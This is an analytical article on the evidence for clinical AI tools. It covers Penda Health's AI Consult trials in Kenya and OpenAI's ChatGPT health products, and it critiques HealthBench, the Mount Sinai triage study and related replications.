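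The more obvious problem was that clinicians often did not click the button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4 percent of visits to 47 percent over eight months. Korom and colleagues put use at about 60 percent. In interviews, some clinicians said they used the tool only for complex cases or to confirm a decision. A clinician who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask for help, so a tool that runs only on request will miss many of the mistakes it could catch.

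Clinicians who rated the advice gave it a thumbs-up 99.5 percent of the time, but a later review was less favorable. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan doctors examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. They judged that the advice followed local guidelines in 99 percent of visits, but they found made-up or inaccurate content in 3.4 percent. In one case the model read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. The doctors found potentially harmful advice, most often about medication, in 115 visits (7.8 percent).

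Chance is very unlikely to explain why Penda's audit found no harmful answers. If 7.8 percent of answers were harmful, a random sample of 99 would contain none only about once in 3,000 tries. Penda's auditors and the doctors probably applied different standards. The doctors counted an answer as harmful if it omitted an important possible diagnosis, and they rated 78 of the 115 concerns as minor. Counting only the 37 major concerns lowers the harm rate to 2.5 percent, and at that rate a sample of 99 would contain no harmful answers about 8 percent of the time. One reviewer was responsible for 10 of the 37, and a later check found that many of the 37 were matters of judgement.

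The review also found that harmful advice appeared in the final notes in 58 percent of the cases where the model gave it, while clinicians acted on only 22 percent of the beneficial advice. Part of this gap may reflect inertia rather than a preference for bad advice, since in 62 percent of visits clinicians changed nothing after reading the model's answer. In many of the major concerns, the model had endorsed a mistake already in the notes. A clinician who left the notes unchanged would appear to have adopted harmful advice in those cases, and to have ignored good advice when the model offered a sound correction. Penda's follow-up found no patient who came to harm because of the model's advice.

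This review came too late to influence the next release. Penda advertised for the reviewers on 30 January 2025, the same day it began giving version 2 to its clinicians. Penda relied mainly on its own audit of 100 cases to judge whether the release was safe. It also relied on further testing by its staff and the fact that clinicians would still make every decision.

### Version 2 and its traffic lights

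Version 2 runs automatically in the background of every visit. It checks the notes at five points: the patient's complaint and vital signs, the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis, and the treatment. A green tick means the model found nothing of concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician may view or ignore. A red alert pops up when the model finds a serious problem. The clinician has to acknowledge the alert before continuing, but can leave the plan unchanged.

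Penda first considered having the software call the model when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, this was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda settled on a check each time the clinician finished typing in an important field and moved to another. But acknowledging a red alert counted as leaving the field in which the clinician was now typing, so the model checked half-written notes and produced another red alert. Engineers stopped acknowledgements from triggering a check.

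Penda also had to adjust the alert thresholds, because clinicians stop reading alerts if there are too many, and the model misses errors if it raises too few. It did this by rewriting the instructions and examples it gave the model. It made missing vital signs a red alert, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Early versions also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These were often reasonable, but acting on all of them would have made clinicians' notes impractically long, so Penda relaxed that threshold. Penda also added the green tick late in the process, because without it clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

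Some faults appeared only in live use. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. It also became so slow when many clinicians used it at once that its advice arrived after they had made their decisions. Engineers reworked the code until answers took less than three seconds on average.

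The most useful discovery was that, in the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts mostly did not act on them. Penda had built a "shadow mode", in which the model checked the notes of clinicians without access to AI Consult but did not show them the results. This let Penda compare how often clinicians with and without access finished a visit with a serious concern unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. That month the rate was 35–40 percent in both groups.

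Penda responded with training and coaching. It appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, and told clinicians how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the others.

### The 2025 quality study

Penda and OpenAI studied this rollout from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, leaving 57 with the tool and 49 without it after some departures. The study covered 39,849 visits by its own headline count. (The two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. OpenAI's web page reverses two digits in the size of one group, which gives the headline figure.)

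OpenAI recruited 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They did not know which clinicians had AI Consult. The main results come from March and April, after the first month of adjustments:

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
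| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

In the first month, by contrast, treatment errors were only 4 percent lower with the tool, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The model was GPT-4o in both periods, so the larger effect later probably came from coaching, practice and the fixes to speed and alerts. This is good evidence for iterative deployment, because Korom and colleagues learned from real use that clinicians were ignoring valid alerts, which more testing of the model alone would not have shown.

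The size of the benefit is less certain. The physicians rated notes without seeing patients, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write longer notes. By the end of the study, the typical note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who gave the same care but described it more fully might have received a better rating. Two physicians rating the same visit also agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and sells access to the model, which is another reason to want independent evidence.

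Patients' reports showed no clear difference between the groups. When Penda called eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group were not feeling better. A gap this small could be due to chance, and only about 39 percent of patients answered. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients whose clinician had prescribed an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they were pleased to get a prescription.

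Staff filed 12 safety reports, seven in the AI group and five in the other. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice created a new risk. Two reports concerned deaths. In the group without access, a young adult with chest pain died after the model, running in shadow mode, had produced red alerts that the clinician could not see. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died early in the rollout. The model had produced red alerts recommending oxygen, but the software did not yet display alerts reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

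### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether fewer errors in the notes meant fewer patients who stayed ill. *Nature Medicine* published it in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

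The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers across all 16 clinics, 52 to use version 2 and 51 to work without it. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients. Randomizing individual patients was impractical because clinicians would have applied what they learned from the tool to patients assigned to care without it.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and events such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six family physicians then decided which events counted. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

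Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The adjusted odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were therefore 23 percent lower with the tool, but the interval runs from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase. The trial did not establish whether AI Consult prevents treatment failures.

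### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The control group did slightly better in the raw percentages, but the AI Consult group did better after adjustment. This can happen when the two groups have different mixes of clinics. The researchers randomised clinicians without balancing the numbers at each clinic, so some clinics had uneven groups. At Pipeline, 585 patients saw a clinician without the tool and only 90 saw one with it. At Zimmerman, the figures were 401 and 1,088.

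An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that patients at clinic B are four times as likely to have a treatment failure as those at clinic A, and that AI Consult prevents a fifth of failures at both:

| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 10 failures in 1,000 patients (1.0%) | 2 in 250 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 10 in 250 (4.0%) | 32 in 1,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 20 in 1,250 (1.6%) | 34 in 1,250 (2.7%) |

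The tool helps at each clinic, but the combined figures make it look harmful because most of the patients seen with it attended the clinic with more failures. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis avoids it by comparing patients within the same clinic and then combining those comparisons.

The adjusted result is the better estimate for that reason, and it was the trial's main analysis. It still depends on a statistical model and on fewer than 200 failures spread over 16 clinics and 103 clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but their method pulls the estimate for each small clinic towards the overall average, so the 14 results are not independent.

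### Better notes and neglected alerts

The clearest gains were again in process measures. The panel reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and gave better ratings to clinicians with AI Consult, though, as in the earlier study, it was rating what clinicians wrote down. The odds of a higher rating were 74 percent greater for the diagnosis, 71 percent for the treatment plan and 68 percent for completeness.

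The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918, neutral in 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 31, and unsafe and inappropriate in 11. The last two groups total 42 alerts, or about 4 percent. This figure is not directly comparable with the 7.8 percent for version 1, because this review covered only red alerts, while the version 1 figure covered full consultations of every kind.

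Clinicians followed 195 of the alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The panel thought the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 439 of those cases, a clinician had no good reason for not fully following sound advice, even if the 716 include every neutral or unsafe alert and every alert that clinicians fully followed. The problem Penda had found in early 2025 had not gone away. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, which may have reduced the tool's effect.

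Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that the advice was seldom wrong but helpful only about half the time (NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*), which suggests one reason for the neglect. A clinician who sees five or six patients an hour may reasonably skim such advice and miss an important alert.

The tool made no clear difference to antibiotic treatment of fever, malaria prescriptions, or the care of high blood pressure and malnutrition. One result favoured the control group. Clinicians without AI Consult classified 54 percent of the relevant patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 50 percent for clinicians who had it (odds ratio 0.88, 95 percent interval 0.78 to 0.98).

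Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model had already identified some of these people as having diabetes, so they no longer counted as merely at risk. That would require about 135 patients to have changed category. But the trial reports only 32 patients diagnosed with diabetes in the AI group and 33 in the control group, although those numbers may leave out people diagnosed before the visit. The result could also be due to chance, because the researchers made nine comparisons of this kind without correcting for their number. If the tool affected none of them and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 37 percent chance that at least one would look statistically significant. Either way, the result is a reason to check diabetes screening in the next version.

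The trial found no sign of serious harm. In the AI group, 14 patients died or were hospitalized, compared with 17 in the control group, and the panel linked none of these events to the tool. But the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 serious harm in 1,560 patients. Penda has around 400,000 visits a year, so the trial cannot rule out as many as 250 serious harms a year if every visit used the tool. The paper's statement that AI Consult "was safe" is therefore stronger than its data support, as the paper partly acknowledges in its discussion of rare harms.

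### How many patients an answer would need

The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2 percent to 1 percent. That is a large effect to expect from a program that comments on notes. A fall from 2.0 to 1.6 percent would be more plausible and still worthwhile, since it would prevent a fifth of failures.

The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is

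n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With rates of 0.020 and 0.016, the term in square brackets is 0.0353 and the squared difference is 0.000016, so each group needs about 17,300 patients.

That assumes the patients are independent, but those who see the same clinician tend to have similar results. The trial's planners allowed for this by multiplying their sample size by 1.5. The same allowance here gives about 26,000 patients per group, or 52,000 altogether, more than five times as many as the trial analysed. If AI Consult prevented a fifth of failures, the trial would have had only about a 22 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result.

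Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, gave a higher estimate. He told NPR that treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Deaths and hospital admissions are even rarer. The researchers considered extending the trial to study them, but decided against it after simulations suggested they would need more than 100,000 patients.

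### What better notes can justify

The figures from the 2025 study imply that physicians found a treatment error in the notes from more than half of the visits without AI Consult. In the trial, at the same network of clinics, treatment failed in only about 2 percent of patients. Most of what the physicians called errors therefore had no effect that a telephone call within 14 days could detect.

Alastair Denniston, who worked on the trial, pointed out that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment, so even much better clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly (University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*). Some benefits may also take longer than two weeks to appear. Njeri described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate led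 her to listen to his heart, and a specialist then confirmed a heart defect. Most of the benefit of finding it would probably come after the two weeks of follow-up.

Continuing to use the tool is a reasonable bet for Penda. The model cost about 4 cents per patient in the trial, or $16,000 a year for 400,000 visits. The trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. If five is right, the model costs about $8 for each failure it prevents, excluding engineering and training. In an unplanned analysis, spending on antibiotics was also 15 cents lower per patient. Clinicians still make the final decision, and Penda can switch the tool off.

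AI Consult may lengthen visits. In the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool typically spent 16.4 minutes attending to a visit, compared with 13.0 minutes without it, but the trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups. Clinicians may also come to depend on the tool. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent during the 2025 study, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes. But neither study took the tool away to test how they would manage without it.

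Some claims made after the 2025 study went well beyond the evidence. Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, said Penda would not want its clinicians practising without AI Consult, according to iAfrica. OpenAI cited the reductions in errors as early evidence from live use when it launched ChatGPT for Healthcare in January 2026. Both statements came before the trial's results. In March 2026, the Kenyan surgeon Nicholas Okumu warned against "premature celebration" in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*.

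Better notes do not justify telling patients that the tool will make them healthier, or letting the model prescribe without a clinician. Clinicians were there to reject the 4 percent of red alerts that were unsafe or inappropriate. Better notes also do not show that the tool would work as well in a rural public clinic without Penda's reliable digital records, on-site laboratories and regular audits. Clinics with weaker care might gain more from good advice, but they might also be less able to act on it or to notice when it is wrong.

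Mateen hopes to bring the tool to health systems around the world. That expansion could supply the missing evidence if its organisers randomly chose which clinics received AI Consult first and followed patients in all of them. Patients from each stage would then count towards the 52,000 needed, and a health system could stop if failures rose. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so this monitoring now depends on the organisations that run the tool.

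### A result about an older model

The model used in the trial was out of date by the time the results appeared. The trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025. The journal received the paper in December, accepted it the following June and published it that month. According to the paper, the trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025. OpenAI says Penda's earlier study used one from August 2024.

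OpenAI reported in July 2025 that scores on HealthBench, its test of health conversations, doubled between GPT-4o and a later model, o3. In May 2026, a month before the trial came out, it released GPT-5.5 Instant and described it as substantially better on health evaluations than its March model (OpenAI). OpenAI says every GPT-5.6 model has since scored higher than GPT-5.5 on a harder version of HealthBench.

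Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to do better. A newer model might raise fewer pointless alerts, and clinicians might then give the rest more attention. But the trial gives little reason to expect that a better model alone would change the results much. The panel already considered 92 percent of the red alerts safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed fewer than 20 percent of them. OpenAI concluded in 2025 that model performance was "no longer the limiting factor".

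A stronger model could make the tool worse. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast. A model that reasons for longer may give better advice, but too late, after the clinician has made the decision. A new model may also make mistakes that GPT-4o did not.

Even so, Penda does not need another randomised trial for every new model. It can run the new model in shadow mode on current visits, have physicians compare its alerts with the old model's, and then give it to a few clinicians before the rest. These steps would reveal common errors and delays within weeks, but not whether fewer patients stay ill. A lasting answer to that question may require a trial in which the model can change partway through.

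## ChatGPT as a source of health advice

People who ask ChatGPT about their health usually have nobody checking the answers, unlike patients at Penda's clinics, where the model's advice goes through a clinician. More than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about their health by January 2026, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare in any given week.

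OpenAI launched its first dedicated health product for consumers that same month. People would have kept asking ChatGPT about their health without it, so the baseline for the new product is ordinary ChatGPT. The baseline for ordinary ChatGPT is harder to identify, because without it some people would have called a doctor, while others would have searched the web or done nothing.

### The releases of 2026

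OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. It let people connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, so that ChatGPT could, for example, compare a new test result with earlier ones. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026) said the product was not for diagnosis or treatment. US medical device law does not cover many chatbots. OpenAI gave access to a small group of early users and put others on a waiting list. People in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were not eligible.

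As evidence of safety, OpenAI cited its own test, HealthBench, and two years of work with more than 260 physicians, who had given feedback on model answers over 600,000 times. The launch post did not include a failure rate. The waiting list delayed access only to the feature that connected ChatGPT to people's records. Anyone still on the list could paste a blood test into ordinary ChatGPT and ask what it meant.

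OpenAI planned to open ChatGPT Health to everyone "in the coming weeks". It did not widen access until 23 July, and then only to adults in the United States. By then, 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January.

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that during the small-scale stage of the release, more than 70 percent of health conversations among people with access took place outside the separate health space. OpenAI therefore let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation. ChatGPT asks for permission each time, unless the user turns the prompts off.

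OpenAI did use what it learned from one release to shape the next, but the lesson was about convenience, and the change weakened a safeguard. In January, OpenAI said that health information and memories would never flow back into other chats. Under the July design, ChatGPT can form memories from health conversations and use them elsewhere, although it does not form them directly from connected records.

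OpenAI also built products for health professionals. ChatGPT for Healthcare, which hospitals can use with patient data, launched on 8 January with eight named US hospital organisations (OpenAI, 2026). In April, OpenAI released a free version, ChatGPT for Clinicians, for verified US physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists (Quartz, 2026). *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a link to patient records in Epic, a widely used hospital record system.

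Agents that click, type and move between programs became available in November. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) gives the example of an MRI scan that an insurer must authorise. The agent finds the information in the patient's record and enters it on the insurer's website. Organisations, developers and individual clinicians all got access on the same day.

All of the test results below come from OpenAI, some of them through Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* and Pennic's *HLTH26* (2026).

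| Release | Test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Healthcare, January | Nine waves of physicians trying to make it fail, over six months | OpenAI adjusted the model's behaviour and its use of sources |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians, April | 6,924 conversations | 99.6% of responses safe and accurate |
| Epic records, September | 27 clinical uses, 4,363 ratings | 99.1% of responses safe |
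| Agents, November | 325 simulated tasks from a clinician's inbox | 99% safe |

These figures are high, but even a 1 percent rate of unsafe results matters when there are many tasks. One percent of 325 is about three unsafe results. At that rate, a hospital that gave an agent 1,000 such tasks a day would get about ten unsafe results a day. The test was so small that the true rate could easily be above 2 percent. OpenAI also ran the models at their maximum reasoning effort, which a hospital trying to limit costs may not do.

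A clinician can still catch the errors. In one test task, the agent read a child's fracture notes and weight records and drafted instructions on ibuprofen doses, but did not send the message or sign the notes. This protects the child only if someone checks the dose. Clinicians at Penda often ignored valid alerts, and a fluent draft may be even easier to approve without checking.

A simulated inbox may also be easier than a real one. HealthRex built *SimEHR*, an imitation of hospital record software for testing agents, because in its view most medical tests give a model tidy information. In a real chart, the agent has to find the right tab, read scanned reports and notice a result that nobody flagged.

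### How HealthBench works

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. Older tests mostly used multiple-choice questions from medical exams, and models were already scoring close to 100 percent on them. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, and the model being tested writes the next reply in each. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies.

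Half of the conversations have 11 criteria or fewer, and language models generated most of the conversations, as *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a Chinese medical benchmark, points out. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something a reply should not do (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains the scheme). Another model, GPT-4.1, reads the reply and decides which criteria it meets. Then

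Score = points for the criteria met ÷ maximum possible points

Suppose a man writes that he feels pressure in his chest, and the physicians give 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 6 for listing warning signs, 5 for asking about his medicines and 4 for explaining possible causes. A reply that does everything except mention the ambulance scores 15 out of 25, or 60 percent, while one that says only "call an ambulance now" scores 40 percent.

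*ClinConsensus* calls this kind of scoring compensatory, because strengths in one area make up for failures in another. Its own benchmark gives no credit to a reply that falls below a threshold. HealthBench can deduct points from the first reply, but only if a physician has written a criterion that covers the omission.

An average over 5,000 conversations also hides how much a model's replies vary when someone asks it the same thing twice. HealthBench measures this variation with worst-of-n. The tester draws n replies to each conversation, keeps the lowest score, and averages these scores across all conversations. If one in 100 replies to a question is dangerous, 20 draws have an 18 percent chance of including a dangerous reply, compared with 1 percent for a single draw.

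Worst-of-n scoring, which grades a model on the worst of n answers to the same question, matters even though nobody asks a question 20 times and follows the worst answer. If 40 million people each ask one question a day, two million of them get a reply from the worst 5 percent. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that scores for the models of the time fell by a third in the worst case, and that the models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

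Models have improved a lot since then. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 conversations on which earlier models did especially badly. GPT-4o scored zero on it, and OpenAI's best models had reached about 40 percent by early 2026. Some of that gain may come from how OpenAI picked the conversations. If you choose questions because existing models did badly on them, a new model will tend to score higher than those models even if it is no better overall.

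Physicians have also lost their lead on these tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors could improve a model's reply by editing it in September 2024, but by April 2025 they no longer could. In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own tasks. OpenAI told TechTarget that GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians beat physicians who had unlimited time and access to the web.

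The automated grading seems sound, since GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. A more serious concern is that OpenAI's physicians help produce both the tests and the training data, so some of the improvement may come from models learning what this group rewards. This improvement is useful if the group's judgement is good, but the tests won't detect problems that the whole group overlooks.

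### Singhal's case for release

Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, argued for release in *Universal Medical Intelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He wants to give many more people access to medical expertise. Patients often have to push hard before a doctor takes a problem seriously, and doctors cannot keep up with new research. A model can read a patient's whole history alongside recent studies and lay out several possible treatments where a busy doctor might mention one.

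Singhal thinks "do no harm" is an excellent principle but that it doesn't settle most cases. A chatbot will miss emergencies if it sends too few people to hospital, and will fill waiting rooms with needlessly frightened people if it sends too many. OpenAI therefore asks hundreds of physicians to judge particular replies, and builds its tests and training data from their judgements.

He describes three layers of evidence. OpenAI tests models before release, studies them in real clinics, and then runs automated classifiers over live conversations to look for safety problems. In OpenAI's work on sensitive mental health conversations, the results of the tests before release closely matched the patterns in live use. If that holds for health advice in general, it is a strong argument for releasing often, because OpenAI could learn most of what it needs to know from inexpensive tests. But the results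 would still match if the tests and the classifiers both missed the same problem.

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, put every test result from the first month of his son's cancer treatment into several models and compared their advice with the oncologists'. The advice differed about half a dozen times, mostly on small matters such as whether to give electrolytes that day. Looking back, Labenz thought the doctors had been right in about two-thirds of these cases, usually because they could see the boy.

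Singhal took this as a reason to give models more context, which is what ChatGPT Health is for. The same case is also good evidence that a chatbot can help a determined user who has specialists nearby, but someone alone at night with chest pain is in a very different position.

The 2025 study at Penda found fewer errors in clinicians' notes but no clear difference in how patients fared, although Singhal said it had found better diagnosis and treatment "outcomes". He also advised people to put health questions to OpenAI's slower reasoning models rather than its "instant" ones, but the instant models were the ones that OpenAI offered to all free users, many of whom presumably have the least access to a doctor.

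OpenAI has since narrowed that gap. In June 2026, it reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, which became available to free users in May, performed about as well as the company's frontier reasoning models on its hardest health tests.

### The Mount Sinai study

The first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February 2026, less than seven weeks after the launch. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai wrote 60 short patient cases covering 21 specialties. Three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each case was.

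The researchers put each vignette to ChatGPT Health under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as having no insurance. Each of the 960 answers had to be one of four letters: A for watching the problem at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to an emergency department now.

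ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 51.6 percent of its answers to emergencies, an error called under-triage. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), ChatGPT Health did well with textbook emergencies such as stroke. But in one asthma case, it advised waiting even though its explanation mentioned early signs of respiratory failure.

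The researchers also found that ChatGPT Health, which was supposed to direct suicidal users to a crisis line, showed the alert more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they planned to hurt themselves. ChatGPT's treatment of suicidal users was already the subject of lawsuits over an earlier model, GPT-4o.

ChatGPT Health still had only its small group of early users when Mount Sinai's announcement said that about 40 million people a day were using "the tool". That number is OpenAI's figure for health questions across all of ChatGPT. The timing was therefore good, because an outside team had found possible faults while few people were using the new product, five months before OpenAI widened access.

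OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that it keeps updating the model. Other researchers could test whether the study reflected typical use.

### What happened when researchers changed the format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University in Sydney began *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* by breaking down the 51.6 percent figure. Only four of the 60 vignettes had D as their sole correct answer. Two described an asthma attack and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each of the four was tested under 16 conditions, giving 64 answers, and 33 of those (51.6 percent) were too low.

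Of those 33 answers, 28 were about asthma. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 88 percent of the asthma answers and 16 percent of the ketoacidosis answers, so the headline result would have been very different with other diseases. Changing details such as the patient's race or insurance produced 16 versions of the same asthma attack, which should not be counted as 16 separate emergencies. The study is good evidence of a problem with these asthma cases, but weak evidence about emergencies in general.

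In the asthma vignette that gave only symptoms, ChatGPT Health answered D in the plain version and C in the other 15. The added details may have changed the answer, or the D may have been luck. It is impossible to tell from one answer per condition. Repeated sampling, as in worst-of-n, would have helped.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then ran two experiments on other models. The original prompt had required the model to choose a lettered answer, use only the information in the message, and ask no clarifying questions. In the first experiment, they gave five models 17 new scenarios. The models were right 64 percent of the time under the original prompt's rules, and 70 percent of the time when they answered a patient's ordinary message in their own words.

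The answer format made the most difference for asthma. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to all 25. Two Claude models were right in all 25 attempts with either format.

An early version of the paper concluded that the format, and not the models' ability, was driving the failures. The second experiment undid that conclusion. This time the researchers used the 60 original vignettes with six models, and kept the medical facts the same while they changed the wording and the form of the answer:

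| Wording and form of answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Free-form answers to ordinary messages, the format closest to real use, now had the worst results. The models under-triaged the four emergencies at about the same rate as the Mount Sinai headline figure.

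The number makes those failures look worse than they were. Two of the models being tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged the free-text answers by assigning each one a letter. They gave every under-triaged answer to the four emergencies a C, which meant "within 24 to 48 hours". For the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones now, see someone today, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale had no option between "now" and C, so advice to be seen today counted as a miss.

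The correct answers are also open to dispute. A physician who reviewed a sample of the replies disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, had to go to an emergency department. This was only one physician's opinion, however, and three physicians had set the original answers.

About 60 percent of the free answers made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, much as a good telephone nurse would. Whether such advice is safe depends on what the patient does next, but in both the original study and the replications the conversation stopped after one reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want tests with scripted patients who answer the model's questions, which seems the obvious next step.

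The replications don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. The product was not available in Australia, so the Macquarie researchers tested the underlying models through a programming interface, using only the plain version of each vignette. ChatGPT Health itself missed one in four of those plain versions. The replications also didn't test the product's crisis alerts. The finding about those alerts doesn't depend on letters or scales, and it stands until someone repeats the test.

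OpenAI responded more fully in its later releases than in its first comment. For the June report, physicians wrote their own answers to health questions, with unlimited time and the internet but no AI. A separate panel compared these with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or a needed referral less often than both the older models and the physicians. Neither that report nor the July launch post mentions a rerun of the Mount Sinai vignettes, although running 960 questions would have cost OpenAI very little.

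### People and chatbots together

These tests all give a model a ready-made question, but a person with symptoms has to decide what to mention, make sense of the reply and act on it. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this whole process in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study of 1,298 people in the United Kingdom.

Each participant read scenarios written by doctors, then tried to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

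On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 percent. They did no better than the control group. Some users left out important details, and others failed to pick the right suggestion from several the model offered.

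Small differences in wording could greatly change the model's advice. Two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The models that Bean and colleagues tested date from 2024 and are well behind current ones. Singhal says that ChatGPT used to ask almost no follow-up questions about health and now asks them much more often, which could fix the failure seen in the study. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and people in real pain may describe it differently. The study is therefore a poor guide to how much ChatGPT helps people today, though it still gives good reason not to judge that from tests of the model alone.

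### Which evidence fits which decision

Replacing an older model with a better one is the easiest release decision to justify. People will ask ChatGPT about their health either way, so OpenAI only needs to know that the new answers are better than the old ones. HealthBench and blind comparisons by physicians are suited to testing this, and together their results are a good reason to give GPT-5.5 Instant to free users.

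Live monitoring can then check that the improvement is real. OpenAI says the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71 percent in two months. It did not publish the share itself, so outsiders cannot tell how many errors remain among billions of messages a week. A monitor for factual errors may also miss under-triage, because a reply can be entirely accurate and still not tell someone to go to hospital when they need to.

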